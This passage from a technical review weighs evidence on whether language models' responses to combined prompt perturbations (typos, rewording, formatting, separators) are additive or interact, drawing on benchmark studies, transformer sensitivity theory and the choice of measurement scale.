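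On the benchmarks with fixed answers, adding the separate losses predicts the combined loss well, with one exception. The heaviest typos lowered LLaMA's MMLU score by 19.1 points in standard English, but by only 5.5 to 7.8 points in second-language-style English. Liu and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that once one change has lowered the score enough, the other can lower it only a little further.

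A single score, LLaMA's clean score, may also be responsible for much of it. The lowest typo rate reduced LLaMA's score in standard English by 10.5 points, compared with 0.6 to 2.0 for the other three models. The clean score enters all 24 of LLaMA's contrasts, so if it is too high, every contrast is too high by the same amount.

The free-response benchmarks are less favourable to the additive view. IFEval's average is close to zero partly because the models disagree. Rewriting alone cost DeepSeek only 0.6 points there, but with typos present it cost about 7. For GPT-5.2 and Qwen, the two changes together did much less damage than the sum. (The four model averages for IFEval come to +3.1, not the stated +1.0, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.)

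On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2's average interaction was −0.21, nearly as large as the 0.22-point drop from the heaviest typos alone. On AlpacaFarm, the average interaction was also negative for every model, but only slightly, and the benchmark's judge agreed with people on just 69 of 96 comparisons in a check.

Liu and colleagues conclude that separate tests don't fully characterize how a model handles the combined changes. This is clearly true of either test alone, and on IFEval and MT-Bench it is often true of the sum of the two losses. But on the fixed-answer benchmarks, adding the two losses would usually have predicted the combined loss to within a few points. The largest error there, for LLaMA on MMLU, would have made the model look less robust than it was, which is safer than making it look more robust.

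### Combined damage on maths problems

A combined loss larger than each separate loss can look like an interaction even when it is smaller than their sum. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) gave thirteen models from 2024 GSM8K problems with two kinds of addition. One was a distracting instruction, such as to put a colour name before every adjective. The other was harmless background, such as the fact that the woman who eats the eggs in the problem is keen on fitness.

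On average, the instruction lowered the share of correct answers by 8.5 points, the background lowered it by 7.0, and the two together lowered it by 12.9. The researchers report that combining the additions made the damage 66% worse, because 12.9 is 66% above the average of the two separate losses. If the effects were exactly additive, the combined loss would be 15.5 points, which is 100% above that average. The observed loss was 83% of the additive prediction, so the pair was mildly antagonistic.

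Individual models were much further from additive. Command R+ lost 41.1 points to the combination, while its separate losses summed to 21.4. Mixtral 8x22B lost 21.4 points, compared with a sum of 39.3. But each score is based on only 56 questions, so one question is worth 1.8 points. If a model gets about 85% right and each of its four scores comes from a separate sample, chance alone gives the contrast between the combined loss and the sum a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, close to the 9.7 observed across the thirteen contrasts.

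The differences between models may therefore be mostly noise. The average contrast, +2.6, is also within one standard error of zero. These data are compatible with additivity, but there are too few of them to rule out fairly large interactions in particular models.

### Predicting three and four changes from one and two

With two switches, a tester can check additivity but not whether the effects of pairs predict those of larger groups. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) examined that question on five tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, everyday images and traffic signs, detecting objects in driving scenes, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The models were small and specialized, not chat models. Each perturbation, such as blur for images or typos for text, was either absent or present at one of five strengths.

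Three perturbations give 6³ = 216 tests, each measuring accuracy over a whole dataset. One test has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. The researchers ran the 91 tests with at most two changes and trained a random forest on the results. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups through a series of questions, such as whether the blur is above level 2, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same group.

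Over 90% of the predictions for the 216 tests were within 10 points of the measured accuracy, although that figure includes the 91 tests used to train the forest. A harder check used the 27 tests in which all three perturbations had strength 3 or more, none of which were used for training. The predicted average for these tests was off by at most 10.9 points on each of the five tasks. Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7%.

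They also report 60% to 80% fewer model runs. Skipping the triples saves 58%, and stopping a test early once its accuracy had settled raised the saving to as much as 83%. (On the question pairs, early stopping saved nothing more.)

With four perturbations there are 1,296 tests, and only 171 (13%) have at most two changes. Training on those 171 gave average errors similar to the ones for three perturbations. It also gave better predictions than training on the same number of randomly chosen combinations.

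These results support the view that interactions are low order, but not that effects add up. A tree can split on blur and then on brightness, so the forest can learn any interaction between two perturbations, including one in which they are harmful only together. Arif and colleagues also describe a simpler rule for perturbations that act independently, under which accuracies multiply. If three changes separately leave accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, all three together leave 50.4%. They note that nobody knows in advance whether the rule holds, and they propose a statistical test of it on the pairs.

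The forest also can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one in its training data, because it averages the outcomes in that data. It would therefore miss a sudden collapse that only three changes together can cause. The small errors suggest that such collapses were uncommon in these five tasks, at least in averages over whole datasets. When testers suspect higher-order effects, Arif and colleagues recommend also running a modest number of triples, which improved the predictions in their own experiments.

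### Why transformers might favour low-order behaviour

The experiments cover a few perturbations and models, so the case would be stronger with a general reason to expect low-order behaviour. One possible reason is that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, are biased towards functions with low average sensitivity.

Take a function that gives a yes-or-no answer to a string of n bits. Its average sensitivity is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings. A function that just reads the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is even, has an average sensitivity of n, because every flip changes the answer. With the two answers coded as +1 and −1, the measure can be written in Walsh coefficients:

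average sensitivity = Σ |S| f̂(S)²

Average sensitivity is the variance of a function's answers multiplied by the mean order of its interactions. If the function outputs yes and no about equally often, the variance is close to 1, so low average sensitivity means a low mean order.

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found the bias even before training. They measured the average sensitivity of transformers with random weights. If all functions were equally likely, about half of all input flips would change the answer. Far fewer did in the random transformers, and fewer than in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time.

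The researchers then trained both types on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until they fitted every label. Both types learned less sensitive functions first, but the transformers ended at lower sensitivity. The labels had no pattern to learn, so the difference came from the networks.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves a result that helps explain this. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, so a single bit in a long input usually has little influence. For the answer to depend on every bit, a later rescaling step has to magnify tiny differences, or the network's weights have to be very large. If a network relies on this magnification, a slight random change to its weights makes it much less sensitive. Highly sensitive solutions are therefore isolated points among the possible weight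 settings, and training is less likely to reach them.

In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, networks that had learned parity became more fragile as the strings got longer. The fragility of networks trained on less sensitive functions, such as a majority vote, hardly changed. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues later studied functions other than yes-or-no functions of bits and found that lower sensitivity was associated with better robustness.

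The bits in these results stand for pieces of the input, whereas a switch such as "add typos" changes many pieces at once. The landscape of switches still can't have a higher order than the landscape of words if each word is changed by at most one switch. For example, if no interaction in the model involves more than three words, then none involves more than three switches. This isn't guaranteed when two switches edit the same word, as when one adds a typo to a phrase that another has reworded.

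The theory differs from a deployed chat model in larger ways. The theorem concerns very long inputs, a single output and transformers that read the whole input at once, whereas chat models usually read from left to right. Hahn and Rofin also show that the obstacle disappears when a model writes out intermediate steps. To compute parity this way, the model only combines the next bit with a running result at each step, so no single step is very sensitive. A model that reasons at length before it answers can therefore compute functions of high order without a fragile solution.

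Low average sensitivity is also a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose a model passes every combination of ten switches except the one in which all ten are on. Of the 1,024 combinations, the failing one has ten flips that change the outcome, and each of its ten neighbours has one. The average sensitivity is therefore only 20/1,024, or about 0.02. But the mean order of the interactions is 5, and no test that turns on nine or fewer switches would reveal the failure. For a model that nearly always passes, average sensitivity is low whatever the order, because the outcome's variance is so small.

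### A few interactions within a single input

Research on explaining model outputs gives more direct evidence about the order of interactions in trained models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) hides different combinations of parts of a single input, such as words, sentences or image patches, and estimates the Walsh coefficients from the changes in the model's output. The method relies on only a few coefficients being large, and it predicted outputs better than the additive methods tested. Most of the important interactions involved fewer than five parts.

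One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". An additive method gives "never" and "fails" separate credit for the positive tone, although each word is negative and the tone comes from the pair. Some interactions involved more than two words. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, usually gave the wrong answer to a trick version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. One interaction behind the wrong answer combined both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model was responding to the familiar form of the puzzle.

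*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, measured how few coefficients are enough to predict a model's output. Film reviews of 256 to 512 words have at least 2²⁵⁶ possible coefficients, but about 200 predicted the output as well as a much larger set did. About 200 were also enough for images with captions. Additive fits stopped improving as the researchers collected more data, while fits with interactions kept improving and were about 15% to 25% more accurate on average. The effects were therefore not strictly additive, but a small number of mostly low-order terms predicted the output well.

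Hiding words is a harsher test than adding typos, because it can remove information the answer depends on. For example, the film review is no longer positive without "never". Perturbations that preserve meaning should probably produce fewer and weaker interactions, so these results may understate how well an additive model would do in ordinary robustness testing.

Butler and colleagues also found that large interactions rarely occur on their own. They took the largest coefficients for each input and removed one part at a time from each interaction. In over 80% of cases on average, the interaction between the remaining parts also had one of the largest coefficients. If this holds for perturbations, a harmful triple would usually have detectable interactions within its pairs, which would help to explain why Arif and colleagues could predict triples.

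But an effect that appears in the Walsh coefficients may not appear when each change is tested alone on the clean input. Suppose a model scores 1 on the clean input and with either change alone, but 0 with both changes together. The coefficients are 0.25 for each single change and −0.25 for the pair. The single-change coefficients are as large in magnitude as the pair's because each change lowers the score on average over the other's settings. A tester who tries each change only on the clean input sees no effect from either.

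### What averages can hide

Most evidence for additivity comes from accuracies averaged over many questions, where interactions on individual questions can cancel out. GPT-5.2's results on GSM8K show how serious this problem can be. Its losses were nearly additive, at 20.8% of the questions for rewriting, 5.8% for typos and 26.4% for the two combined.

Suppose for simplicity that no change turns a wrong answer into a right one. If no question fails under both changes when each is made alone, the two groups of failures cover 26.6% of the questions and can account for the whole combined loss. But some questions probably fail under either change alone, in which case the groups overlap and cover less.

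If failures from typos and failures from rewriting were unrelated, they would overlap on about 1.2% of the questions and together cover 25.4%. At least 1% of the questions must then have failed only when both changes were present. If every question that failed with typos also failed with rewriting, that minimum rises to 5.6%. So when the separate failures overlap, an additive average requires some questions to fail only when both changes are present.

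This is consistent with the additive view if that view is a claim about averages. A developer who wants to know how much accuracy a model will lose on messy prompts doesn't need to know which questions it will get wrong. The view can also hold for single questions if the effects add on a finer scale than right or wrong, as they did for most of the joint failures that Duan and colleagues classified by the model's margin between answers.

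The work on hidden words examines one input at a time, so interactions on different questions can't cancel. On the inputs that Butler and colleagues used to study which interactions occur together, the fitted terms explained more than 90% of the variance in the model's output. This is good evidence that interactions within a single input are mostly low order. But the figure is an average over thousands of random ways of hiding words, so a fit this good could still miss a particular combination that makes the model fail.

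## The view that model behaviour is rugged

Arguments for the rugged view usually start from prompt sensitivity, where trivial edits can cause large changes in accuracy. Such changes can also occur in an additive landscape, so showing ruggedness also requires evidence that an edit's effect depends on the rest of the prompt.

### Large swings from small edits

The best-known study of prompt formatting, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), used models that are now long out of date. Sclar, Choi and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts for the same prompt by varying the capitalization of labels, the separators after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of lists. They tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 53 classification tasks.

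On one task, removing the colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Such cases were extreme, and with ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, and the table shows the resulting accuracies on MMLU.

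| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 45.6 |

The gap between the best and worst scores can depend on a single low score. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The other 29 separators averaged about 70.6%.

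Adding a line that names the separator raised Qwen2.5's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. (The average doesn't show whether the gap between separators also narrowed.)

More recent models still lose accuracy when someone rewords a question. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The researchers replaced words with synonyms in one version of each benchmark and rearranged sentences in another. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and rearrangement by 1.6. On SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer in a passage, the losses were closer together, at 3.4 and 2.7 points on a measure of word overlap.

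Some of the loss from synonyms may come from substitutions that damaged the questions. In the paper's example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Nineteen of the 23 models lost between 7.0 and 10.2 points on MMLU, and the four weakest lost less. Questions that no longer had a clear answer would produce similar losses in models of very different ability.

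The evidence on model size is mixed. In Kostić and colleagues' results, larger models' scores fell more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 with size) but less on SQuAD and on a set of clinical questions. Part of the MMLU correlation arises because the smallest models' scores were already low, with two of them starting at 13% and 26% on questions with four options.

None of these results shows an interaction between input changes. Su and colleagues varied one character, and Kostić and colleagues never combined synonyms with rearrangement. Sclar and colleagues did vary several features at once, and found that format could reverse comparisons between models. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. So a format's effect depends on the model, but this doesn't show that it depends on other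 features of the prompt.

Sclar and colleagues came closer to answering that question by testing LLaMA-2-7B with 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks. For each formatting feature, they checked whether any two of its values gave clearly different accuracies, meaning that the middle halves of the two accuracy distributions did not overlap. This was true of the separator after a label on 43% of tasks, of capitalization on 3%, and of the brackets around list numbers on none.

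The researchers concluded that few single features predict performance. But their test is too strict to distinguish a rugged landscape from an additive one. Suppose that five on-off features each change accuracy by exactly 10 points, whatever the others are set to. With one feature held at either value, the middle half of the scores spans 20 points because the other four features still vary. Switching the feature shifts that range by only 10 points, so the two ranges overlap. Every feature therefore fails the test, even though the landscape is perfectly additive.

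### Tests on newer models

Frontier models handle some rewordings almost perfectly. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that they scored extremely well on consistency when asked 20 short factual questions, each in three framings, such as a neutral request, a promise of reward and a threat of punishment.

Results on harder tasks are less reassuring. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. Claude Sonnet 5 bid this way when given the ordinary description. When the researchers restated the rules as a menu, its bids missed the item's value by 8.7 units on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from 0.12 to 2.24. The restatement made no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini.

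*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score how well a robot followed an instruction. It measures how often paraphrasing the instruction leads to contradictory scores for the same behaviour. Larger models in a family tended to be less consistent. Reasoning before scoring made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so.

*Dating the Model* (2026) suggests one reason why reasoning might not help. It examines the date that many chat services insert into a hidden part of the prompt. GPT-5.1's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, varied by up to 4% over one week in December 2025, though other daily changes in the service could also explain this. The researchers could set the date themselves for Llama 3.1 8B, and there the date had a larger effect when the model wrote out its reasoning. The date affected the first few words of the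 reasoning, and each later word depended on the earlier ones, so small differences could grow into different answers. If that happens generally, long reasoning could make the effects of combined edits harder to predict.

*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) provides the clearest example of an interaction. It tests whether irrelevant background text makes a model more cautious in a later decision. Negative text made three closed models more cautious in all six prompt formats tested. But Gemma, an open model from Google, became more cautious in some formats and less cautious in others, which is a sign interaction between the text and the format. Across five open models, moving the instruction to reply with only an answer into a higher-priority message reduced the effect of negative text by 7.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 10.1). This reduction is the size of the interaction contrast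 between the text and the instruction's position.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 are relevant to ruggedness, but their designs limit what they can show about it. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) covers changes in social tone, surface noise and sentence structure, on the assumption that a model can be stable under one kind of change and not another. But each variation makes only one kind of change.

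*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) covers 18 models, 16 of which came out after late July 2026. It has four variants of each of 315 prompts, but the researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once. Some variants also have a different correct answer from the original. Failure rates on such a set would overstate how fragile models are under ordinary rewording.

### Three prompts in a row

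Sclar and colleagues also tested ruggedness directly, using chains of three formats in which each format changes one feature of the previous one. They reasoned that on a smooth landscape, accuracy should often rise at both steps or fall at both steps. They sampled 300 chains for each of 24 tasks and measured each format's accuracy on 250 questions. Accuracy moved in the same direction at both steps in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the other tasks.

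If the three scores were unrelated, all six orders would be equally likely. Two of the six are monotonic (rising or falling throughout), so the expected share is one third, which is almost exactly the observed share.

If effects are perfectly additive, two edits that change different features move the score by fixed amounts, a and b. The triple is monotonic only if a and b have the same sign, which happens half the time when the signs are random. The useful range of the test therefore runs from 33% for unrelated scores to only 50% for additive effects.

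The share can also be converted into γ, the correlation between an edit's effect before and after another edit. For features with two values, the correlation between the first change in score and the second is −(1 − γ)/2. This follows from the relation between γ and the autocorrelations ρ(1) and ρ(2). If the changes are roughly normally distributed, the standard formula for two such variables having the same sign gives

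monotonic share = 1/2 − (1/π) arcsin((1 − γ)/2)

The share is one half when γ = 1 and one third when γ = 0. The earlier invented example with typos, separators and line breaks had a γ of 0.78, which corresponds to a share of about 46%. Sclar and colleagues' two results correspond to γ values of about −0.05 and 0.01, so by this measure the format landscapes look like random scores.

Measurement noise moves the share in the same direction. At 50% accuracy, a score from 250 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If luck raises the middle score, the first change looks more positive and the second more negative, so fewer triples appear monotonic. The table shows the expected share on an additive landscape with independent errors of this size.

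| Typical effect of one edit (standard deviation, points) | Monotonic triples expected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 1 | 34% |

Noise alone could explain the published shares only if typical effects were no larger than about 1.5 points. That is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that, under the same scoring method, 24% of single edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points. Even if the other 76% had no effect, an additive landscape would give a share of about 40%. The noise was probably also smaller than in the table, because the researchers kept the questions in a fixed order and the formats in a triple are likely to have shared the same questions.

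The test could still miss some additive structure for two reasons. If both edits change the same feature, such as from a colon to a dash and then to a line break, the expected share of triples that strictly rise or fall is one third even on an additive landscape. Ties also lower this share, because a triple with a tie counts as neither. If one triple in six contained a tie, one third of all triples would be 40% of the triples without ties.

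These details probably don't explain the whole shortfall from 50%, so the triples are strong evidence that formatting choices interacted heavily in these older models, at least when the researchers scored answers by matching the start of the output. (Later debate concerns how much this scoring contributes.) The triples are weaker evidence about other edits, such as typos or paraphrases, or about newer models.

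### Landscapes of whole prompts

*Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) compared two sets of prompts using the autocorrelation method from biology. The prompts asked Llama 3.2, a small open model, to check statements for errors. One set contained all 1,024 combinations of ten elements, each telling the model to look for one type of error, such as spelling or logic. The other contained 1,000 prompts from an automated search for wordings as different from one another as possible.

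Hintze measured the distance between prompts from their embeddings. In the systematic set, the correlation between scores declined steadily with distance, and he called this landscape smooth. In the diversified set, the correlation was low for the closest prompts, peaked at a distance of about 0.3 and then fell again. He called this landscape rugged and concluded that the choice of prompts determines the kind of landscape a researcher sees.

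But the correlations in the smooth landscape reached only about 0.15. *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026), a study of software settings, uses 0.5 as a rough threshold for a smooth landscape and 0.2 for a highly rugged one. By that rule, Hintze's smooth landscape would count as highly rugged. An additive landscape with ten switches should have a correlation of 0.8 between combinations that differ in one switch. The comparison is inexact because embedding distance is not the same as the number of switches that differ, but 0.15 is far below 0.8.

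Noise could explain much of the apparent ruggedness. The scores in the systematic set clustered around 50%. If all 1,024 prompts had a true accuracy of 50%, and a model judged both versions of 100 statements once with each prompt, independent errors would give the scores a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The highest score would then be about 61%, which Hintze's simulated searches also reached. The errors were probably somewhat smaller, because a model judges some statements the same way every time. Still, scores this close together can't show whether a landscape is smooth or rugged.

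The diversified set has different problems. In simulated searches, random walks with small steps stayed at about 9% accuracy, while walks with steps of 0.4 to 0.5 or more reached 54%. Hintze took this as confirmation that small edits could not escape local peaks. But the set was built to be diverse, so it had few close neighbours by design. No two prompts were closer than 0.102, and a walk limited to smaller steps could not move at all.

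Some prompts also scored near zero, far below what guessing would score on a choice between correct and incorrect. The wording of these prompts may have changed the task, in which case the differences between prompts include differences between tasks. Hintze's scores for all 1,024 systematic prompts are public, so researchers could calculate the Walsh coefficients directly instead of using the comparison by embedding distance.

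*SAGE* contains a distance analysis of three tasks for DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model. Instead of correlations, the researchers calculated the semivariance, which is half the average squared difference in accuracy between prompts at a given distance d. They fitted the curve

semivariance = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a))

The range a determines how quickly the correlation between two prompts' accuracies, e^(−d/a), falls as the distance d between the prompts grows. The last two columns of the table give this correlation at two distances.

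| Task | Prompts | Range a | Correlation at 0.1 | Correlation at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning descriptions of financial formulas into code | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Carrying out tasks in simulated apps | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling items in financial text | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The labelling task is much smoother than the other two. The researchers suggest that a rule for telling apart one group of similar labels also helps with other groups, so related prompts succeed or fail together. Neighbouring prompts in the other two landscapes still have related scores. Accuracies are still related at a distance of *a*, where their correlation is 0.37.

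This picture is consistent with the results on formatting, because the fitted curve is poorly suited to detecting sudden jumps between nearly identical prompts. Two prompts that differ only in using a colon or a dash have almost the same embedding, so any difference in their scores would go into c₀, the semivariance that remains as the distance approaches zero. *SAGE* treats c₀ as measurement noise and leaves it out of the correlations. The figures therefore describe the broad trend of the landscape, which may also have many small jumps.

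The prompts were also not a random sample, because they came from runs of an automated search and had ranked among the two best at some stage. Such prompts often descend from one another, so they share wording and gains in accuracy. The analysis is better evidence about the region a search explores than about the edits that ordinary users make.

### Interactions between words

Editing a prompt template can change how a model combines the words of a question, even when the answer stays the same. Qin, Wang and colleagues looked for such changes in 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). They took questions mainly from two multiple-choice benchmarks and used five templates that differed in details such as separators and capital letters.

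The researchers masked different combinations of words in a question and its answer options, and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer. They calculated the interaction for every set of words using the formula with a single reference input, in this case the question with all words masked. They kept the salient interactions, meaning those whose size exceeded about a tenth of the largest, and compared them between templates.

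One example question asks which animal does not lay eggs. Between two templates, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

Across the data, when a template edit changed the answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign. Another 43% to 47% more than doubled or fell by more than half, and only 3% to 7% stayed similar. Most interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same, with 60% to 80% changing substantially in individual cases.

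Half is also the share of reversals to expect if the interactions under the two templates had nothing to do with each other. When the answer changes, knowing an interaction's sign under one template is therefore almost useless for predicting its sign under the other. (Questions on which the answer changes are, of course, the ones where the template matters most.)

This is compatible with Butler and colleagues' finding that a few mostly low-order interactions can predict a model's output around a single input. A short list of interactions may be enough for each template, but the list may differ between templates. If so, a tester could predict the effects of word changes within one template but would have to start again after changing the separators.

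To compare models, Qin and colleagues average the following ratio over the salient interactions, where I₁ and I₂ are the same interaction's values under two templates:

|I₁ − I₂| / ((|I₁| + |I₂|)/2)

The ratio is 0 when nothing changes and 2 whenever the sign reverses, however small the two values are. A value that doubles without changing sign gives 0.67. The 50 models ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Unrelated values from the same normal distribution would average 1.44, or more if most values were close to zero, as they are in these models.

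Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, were less sensitive than models that route each word to a few specialized subnetworks. Adding worked examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and most of the reduction came from the first example.

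The results on model size and examples differ from those of some accuracy studies. Su and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B was about as sensitive to separators as the 8B version, and that adding more examples did not remove this sensitivity. But they changed the character between the examples, so each extra example added another copy of the perturbation. Examples in a consistent format may well help a model ignore other details of the template.

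### Do large sums exaggerate the instability?

Qin and colleagues also found that interactions among many words were the least stable, and that the four factors mainly stabilized interactions among few words. They conclude that models find it difficult to learn stable high-order interactions. But the way the formula combines outputs could produce both patterns even if models had no such difficulty.

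An interaction among k words adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. Suppose that changing the template shifts each output by a small random amount with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. The variances add up, so the interaction shifts by a random amount with standard deviation

2^(k/2) × σ

For two words this is 2σ, and for eight words 16σ. The question about eggs has 13 words, counting the answer options, and Qin and colleagues' high-order group for it consists of interactions among nine or more words. Each of these interactions combines at least 512 outputs.

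Suppose every interaction has a true value of 1, whatever its order, and each template adds its own random shifts to the outputs. The table shows how often the two templates would then give an interaction opposite signs.

| Words in the interaction | Outputs combined | Opposite signs, σ = 0.3 | Opposite signs, σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 32% | 9% |
| 6 | 64 | 45% | 32% |
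| 8 | 256 | 49% | 45% |

High-order interactions appear much less stable than low-order ones, even though the template disturbs every output equally. Halving the disturbance nearly eliminates reversals for pairs of words but hardly changes how often they occur for groups of eight. This resembles the published finding that instruction training, larger size, dense architecture and worked examples stabilize mainly low-order interactions.

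The calculation is probably an upper bound on the exaggeration. Similar masked inputs are likely to shift together when the template changes, and shifts that are the same for all outputs cancel. Qin and colleagues also used a method that favours a few large interactions, which may remove some of the random variation. But the calculation still casts doubt on a comparison between orders that doesn't correct for the number of outputs.

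Pairs are less vulnerable because each combines only four outputs. The share of pairs that reverse sign would therefore be better evidence of ruggedness than the overall figure of about half, which mixes all orders. Walsh coefficients would allow a fairer comparison between orders, because each averages all 2ⁿ outputs for n words. Independent shifts in the outputs would produce errors of the same size in coefficients of every order, so any extra instability at high orders would have to come from the model.

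## The view that much of the ruggedness comes from measurement

Testers infer interactions from scores, and each score depends on its unit, the rule for marking answers, chance, and whether the edited question still has its original answer. Any of these can produce an interaction contrast even if a model's responses to input changes simply add up. On the measurement view, these factors account for much of the ruggedness researchers report.

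### Adding points, proportions or odds

The same four scores can look additive, synergistic or antagonistic depending on the unit. GPT-5.2 solved 96.8% of the GSM8K problems in their original form, 71.7% after rewriting with the Arabic-based rules of Liu and colleagues, 91.0% with the heaviest typos and 64.6% with both changes.

| Unit in which effects add | Predicted accuracy with both (%) | Measured minus predicted | Interpretation |
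|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy points | 65.9 | −1.3 | Nearly additive |
| Log accuracy | 67.4 | −2.8 | Slightly synergistic |
| Log-odds | 45.9 | +18.7 | Strongly antagonistic |

Adding changes in log accuracy is the same as multiplying proportions. Rewriting leaves 74.1% of the original accuracy and typos leave 94.0%, so the two together should leave 69.6%, which is an accuracy of 67.4%. For log-odds, the tester starts from the ratio of right to wrong answers, which is about 30 to 1 on the original problems. Rewriting divides this ratio by 11.9 and typos divide it by 3.0. Dividing by both gives 0.85 to 1, or a predicted accuracy of 45.9%.

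At this typo rate, the combined score for each of the eight language backgrounds is within 2.1 points of the additive prediction, below the multiplicative prediction, and more than 10 points above the log-odds prediction.

Each unit corresponds to a different assumption about what the changes do. Points add if the two changes break different problems. Proportions multiply if each change breaks a random share of the problems, independently of the other change. Log-odds add if each change shifts the log-odds of a correct answer by a fixed amount and all the problems are equally hard.

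The condition that problems be equally difficult matters a lot. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are 6 on half the problems and 1 on the other half, and each of two changes lowers them by 2 on every problem. The effects then add exactly in log-odds on each problem. Average accuracy is 86.4% with neither change, 62.5% with either one and 46.4% with both. But a tester who converts the averages to log-odds and adds the effects will predict 30.5% with both, and will report a strong antagonistic interaction that isn't present on any problem.

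For GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, the effect of typos is simplest to describe in percentage points. The heaviest typos lowered accuracy by 5.8 points in standard English and by 5.6 to 7.9 points in the eight rewritten versions, although accuracy without typos ranged from 71.7% to 96.8%. In log-odds, the drop was 1.10 in standard English but only 0.29 to 0.51 in the rewritten versions. Log-odds also magnify small errors in scores near 100%. If accuracy on standard English without typos had been one point lower, the log-odds prediction for the lowest-scoring rewritten version with the heaviest typos would have been 52.9% instead of 45.9%, while the prediction from points would have changed by only one point.

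### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Taking logarithms changes the distances between scores but keeps their order. Any other relabelling that keeps the order is also a change of scale, and some interactions disappear under a suitable one. Suppose accuracy is 90% with no changes, 80% with one change, 85% with another and 60% with both. If we relabel 90, 85, 80 and 60 as 3, 2, 1 and 0, the interaction contrast becomes 0 − 1 − 2 + 3 = 0.

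For two switches, an order-preserving relabelling of the scores can remove the interaction whenever neither switch's effect changes sign and no scores are tied. No such relabelling can remove a sign interaction, because the switch's two effects keep their opposite signs and so can't become equal.

*Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data* considers the 24 possible orders of four different scores. Eight imply a positive contrast and eight a negative one, whatever the exact scores are. In the other eight, each switch moves the score in the same direction whether the other switch is on or off, and the order doesn't determine the contrast's sign. *Sign Epistasis and the Geometry of Interactions* (2018) states that, for two switches, the order of the scores implies an interaction exactly when there is a sign interaction.

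According to *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a paper on gene-environment interactions, any nonlinear change of scale will, given enough data, make an additive trait show statistically significant interactions. But a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another has an interaction on every scale.

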